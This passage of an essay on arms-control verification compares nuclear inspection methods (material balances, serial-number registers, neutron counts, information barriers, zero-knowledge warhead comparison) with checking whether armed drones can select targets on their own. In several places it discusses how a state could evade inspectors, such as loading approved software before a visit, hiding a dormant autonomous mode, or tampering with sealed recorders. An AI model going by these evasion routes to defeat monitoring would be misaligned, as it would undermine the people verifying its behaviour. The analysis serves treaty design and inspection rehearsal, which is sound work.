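Inspectors use the conversion times to set a detection time, the time available for noticing that material has gone before it can become a bomb. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs checking much more often than a store of low-enriched uranium. At each plant, inspectors also check a balance:

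material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even when nothing has been taken, because instruments have errors and some plutonium sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the errors in the balance have a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, inspectors should react only if more than 9.3 kilograms seem to be missing. If the state took 8 kilograms, inspectors would notice about 37 per cent of the time. At a plant ten times the size, with proportionally larger errors, they would notice the same loss less than 2 per cent of the time.

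Inspectors therefore use other evidence besides the balance. They put seals on containers that show whether they have been opened, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can detect particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. If a state declares that a plant makes only low-enriched reactor fuel but dust from the plant contains highly enriched uranium, the state has to explain where that uranium came from.

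One trick the IAEA prepares for is borrowing, in which a state brings in nuclear material from another plant to fill a gap while inspectors are present. An army could similarly load an approved program onto its drones before an inspection. A simultaneous inspection of the other plant could find the gap left by the borrowed material, but copying a program leaves no such gap.

These methods work because plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make in quantity, can be weighed, and gives off radiation. An autonomous targeting program has none of these properties. There is no amount of it below which a state can be considered harmless. Converting a permitted drone into a prohibited one may take a few minutes, so inspectors who based the timing of their visits on conversion time, as the IAEA does, would have to be present continuously.

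Even with plutonium, the accounts cover only what inspectors know about. In the 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities, notably in Iraq, led the IAEA to look for evidence that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement from 1997, gave inspectors more information and access for this purpose.

The IAEA also has little experience of inspecting weapons in service, which inspectors of autonomous weapons would have to do. Its comprehensive safeguards agreements cover peaceful activities. If a state wants to use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose, such as a submarine's reactor, it can arrange for safeguards not to apply to the material during that use.

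### Missiles by serial number

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because both sides had nuclear weapons and meant to keep many of them. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year the governments exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with that data.

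Warheads were harder to count because a missile's nose cone hides them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could see how many there were. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that shorter-range warheads, which these counts left out, have largely remained outside formal verification.

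The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits about its own performance on a test flight. The 1991 START treaty generally barred them from encrypting it, and New START required them to share recordings of a few tests a year. States could similarly agree to share flight logs from drone tests, which resemble telemetry. But other states might never learn of a small drone test in a quarry, whereas they can see a long-range missile test on radar and ask for the data if it doesn't arrive.

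The identifiers may be the most useful idea to copy. Once every permitted missile is on a list, an unlisted missile is a violation, whatever its owner intended. If states registered armed drones in the same way, an examiner who found a wreck without a registered number could show a breach without working out how the target was chosen. An army that put the same number on two drones would risk exposure if the enemy recovered both. Registration would help detect the unregistered weapons that sealed records miss, but it would not show how a registered drone had attacked. It would also take far more work than listing the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side.

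### What remains since February 2026

New START stopped working as a verification system well before it expired. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data and denied Russia inspections.

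The period after inspections stopped shows how much they had contributed. According to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the US State Department detected no Russian breakout from the limits. But the department reported three years in a row that, without inspections, it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Similarly, an outside observer cannot see whether a drone can choose its own targets.

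The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two countries' strategic weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally for another year. Russia says it will stay within them as long as the United States does. The treaty no longer requires either country to admit inspectors, exchange data or refrain from interfering with the other's satellites and other national technical means. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* counts the commitment not to interfere as a source of mutual confidence.

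On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In December the United States was still not negotiating nuclear limits with either country, according to the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). If states copied the inspections for drones, they would be copying a system that its members have abandoned.

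### Bombers that look like tankers

An earlier treaty, SALT II, dealt with aircraft that looked alike but were used for different purposes. It limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also used some of its bomber designs as tankers and submarine hunters. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in June 1979. Neither ratified it, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

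The negotiators required "functionally related observable differences." The treaty's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines these as visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify them by national technical means. For example, a tanker with no bomb bay doors can't drop bombs from inside its fuselage. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

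In some cases a visible label was enough. B-52s that carried long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that did not, so the United States gave the B-52Gs that carried them a rounded fairing where the wing joined the fuselage. The fairing was not needed to launch the missiles. Such a label is useful on a bomber because there are few bombers and modifying one takes time and a hangar. A painted stripe on a drone would be almost worthless, since a soldier could paint over it in a minute.

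An equivalent difference for autonomy would have to show that a drone cannot select a target. The missing antennas on the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia are a functionally related difference, but they suggest autonomy, because without antennas no human could command the drones by radio. An optical fibre shows that a human can control a drone, but the drone may also carry a computer that can choose targets. Removing the camera would prevent most automatic target recognition, but also most remote piloting.

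The simplest kind of drone, which only relays video to its pilot, is probably the best candidate for a system that outsiders could confirm is not autonomous. But nobody can see that it lacks a targeting processor without opening it, so it would fail SALT II's requirement that the other side be able to verify such a difference from a distance.

Cruise missiles gave the negotiators a similar problem. According to the foreword to a monograph by Huisken, outsiders could not reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft that carried it. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type as long-range if one had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test. It also counted every pilotless aircraft of a type as a weapon if either side had tested or deployed one to deliver weapons, even if most aircraft of that type only took photographs.

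States could apply the same rule to autonomy. If one drone were proven to have attacked without a human command, every drone of that type would count as autonomous, unless the owner gave the remotely operated version a difference that inspectors could check. The advantage is that the owner would have to make its remotely operated drones distinguishable, so outsiders would not have to find the autonomous ones. However, the rule would settle only the capability claim, and armies might respond by renaming each software version and calling it a new type.

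### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The SS-25 remained legal because its range was 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to put SS-25s at some former SS-20 bases, in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

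Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by their warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes the method. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base for each missile and measured the fast neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. At those inspections, the team measured each canister from outside while the hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data.

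If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile was not considered banned. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Three warheads of the same kind would give off about three times as many neutrons as one, so the margin allowed for a good deal of measurement error without the risk of mistaking three warheads for one.

The neutron readings were evidence of the number of warheads but not of the type of missile carrying them, so an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed. Inspectors could therefore also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings. If one canister in nine hid a banned missile that had passed the neutron check, one inspection would have a one-in-nine chance of finding it, and six inspections would have about a one-in-two chance.

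Fujimoto and Benz found no counterpart in AI for this neutron measurement. The closest equivalent for a drone might be to show its camera a film of trucks and measure how hard its processor works. Inspectors could first take a benchmark from a drone known to select targets by itself. But terminal guidance and navigation by terrain images also keep a processor busy, and the owner can switch off the autonomous mode for the test, which is impossible with a warhead's neutron emissions.

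Opening canisters at random doesn't carry over well either. Inspectors could see which missile a canister held, but after opening a drone they would still have to examine the software on its computer.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Future treaties may require states to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would then have to confirm that each object the host presents is a real warhead without learning its design. Even a simple measurement can reveal a lot. In 1989, the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to the Black Sea to measure the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the resulting publications are probably the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

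An information barrier is equipment that measures a warhead but shows the inspector only a yes or no. It solves the problem of secrecy only if both sides trust it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the barrier then becomes the hard thing to verify, instead of the warhead. Its chips may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray images to show whether somebody has added a hidden function.

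The proposed circuit has no digital parts. It is made from about 500 components, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray the components or take a sample of them apart. The test object sits in a beam of neutrons, and different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and shows the total in a row of lights. Only 15 components handle the raw signal.

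In tests, the circuit gave matching results for plates of highly enriched uranium and different results for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam helped conceal the object's details. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not yet addressed how to check the detector, cables or power supply.

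This design, like most recent ones, compares each object with a reference warhead, so the inspectors don't need to know what a warhead should look like. But the reference must be genuine, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that the value of every measurement depends on this. One solution is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspectors pick at random, since a state is unlikely to put fake warheads on missiles it relies on for deterrence.

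### Glaser, Barak and Goldston's method

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads without recording secret information. Their method is a physical version of the cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs used for AI models. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment with the method.

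The detectors are filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes them to neutrons in the negative of the warhead's image. During the inspection, neutrons pass through the warhead and add the positive image. If the two images match, every detector ends up with the same expected number of bubbles.

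Suppose the agreed dose would produce 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in front of it. Philippe and colleagues report that an inch of steel reduces the neutrons by 44 per cent, so a detector behind a two-inch steel cube would gain only about 376 bubbles. The host loads that detector with 824 bubbles in advance, so it has about 1,200 after the test. The inspector sees the same total behind every part of the object, with random variation of about 35, and learns nothing about what is inside.

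If the host has replaced the steel with aluminium, which reduces the neutrons by only 27 per cent per inch, about 640 bubbles are added to the 824. The total of about 1,464 is far outside the random variation. The inspector also learns something about the object from this total, so a host who cheats risks giving away information.

A host might try to cheat by preparing a matching negative for a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object, including the reference warhead. If there are n objects in total, and a mismatched pair escapes detection with probability β, the host's chance of getting away with it is at most

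1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent. Repeating the test with newly prepared detectors would reduce it to less than 4 per cent.

The 2016 experiment used aluminium and steel cubes under a hood instead of warheads. The researchers confirmed an arrangement identical to the reference and could distinguish arrangements that differed significantly from it. Later work has moved closer to real weapons material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a way to compare the isotopes and shape of two objects. By its calculations, putting one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the beam as an encrypting filter would keep inspectors from inferring anything useful about the warhead.

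### Where the comparison with software fails

Inspectors can compare two programs much more easily than two warheads, because they only need to compare hashes. Deciding what to conclude from a match is harder.

Once inspectors have confirmed that an object is a genuine warhead, they can seal it in a container and watch it until the host state takes it apart. The state then has one fewer warhead and needs more plutonium or uranium to replace it. But an army that deletes an autonomous targeting program in front of inspectors may have a copy on another disk, and the inspectors' measurements could not rule this out.

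Seals are also less useful for drones than for warheads, which can't change inside their containers. Someone can change a drone's software over its radio link without touching the drone, so an unbroken seal on the case doesn't show that the software is the same. Attestation could only partly address this problem.

Drones also lack an equally trustworthy reference for comparison. Inspectors can trust a warhead from a randomly chosen missile as a reference because its owner had good reason to put a real one there. For drones, the reference would be a program that inspectors had approved because it required human commands. The army has no comparable reason to use that program in battle and may gain an advantage by replacing it.

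A state that dismantles warheads wants to prove that an object is a weapon, whereas an army accused of autonomous attacks wants to prove that its drones lack an ability. Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to confirm an absence too. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the INF neutron detectors under START and New START to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, as the host had declared. They could do this because they knew what radiation to look for, but a dormant autonomous mode emits nothing an inspector could detect from outside.

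### One instrument that both sides trust

Even a good measurement is useless if one side thinks the other has rigged the instrument. Inspectors fear that it will pass a fake as genuine, and the host fears that it will record secrets. At the Votkinsk missile factory in March 1990, American inspectors used an X-ray scanner to check canisters leaving the plant. In The Moscow Times (2015), an inspector recalls a stand-off over a canister that the Americans had been unable to scan. The American commander asked the Soviets to open it, at a time when the factory already owed $27,000 for late deliveries.

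Britain and Norway began practising for such problems in 2007, under what became the UK–Norway Initiative. In their first exercises, Norway played a state with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector. Playing the opposite role made each country think about what the other would need before it could trust the result. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon, so nobody had to handle real secrets. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier.

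Jointly designed instruments still need checks, because whoever has the finished instrument alone may be able to alter it. In Philippe and colleagues' method, the host therefore makes more detectors than the inspection needs. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to test. During the inspection, both sides measure the neutron dose with their own equipment.

States could treat Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes in the same way. If an army supplied 20 boxes and the inspectors chose ten at random to take apart, a single rigged box would have an even chance of being among them. But the other ten would go into drones and control stations, where the army would have them to itself for months. Both sides can watch an instrument for checking warheads throughout an inspection, but they cannot both watch a recorder on a battlefield, so the recorder would need much stronger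 protection against tampering than the devices in these trials.

States could still rehearse inspections on cheap drones that contain no secrets. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a model for this, an exercise in which a team practised confirming that objects at a Swiss site were not nuclear weapons. UNIDIR and its partners wrote the inspection rules beforehand, based partly on those of New START and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. In a trial for autonomy, the host could hide an autonomous mode in some of the drones, as in the proficiency test for laboratories. The organisers could then measure how often the inspectors missed the mode and how often they reported it in a drone that didn't have it.
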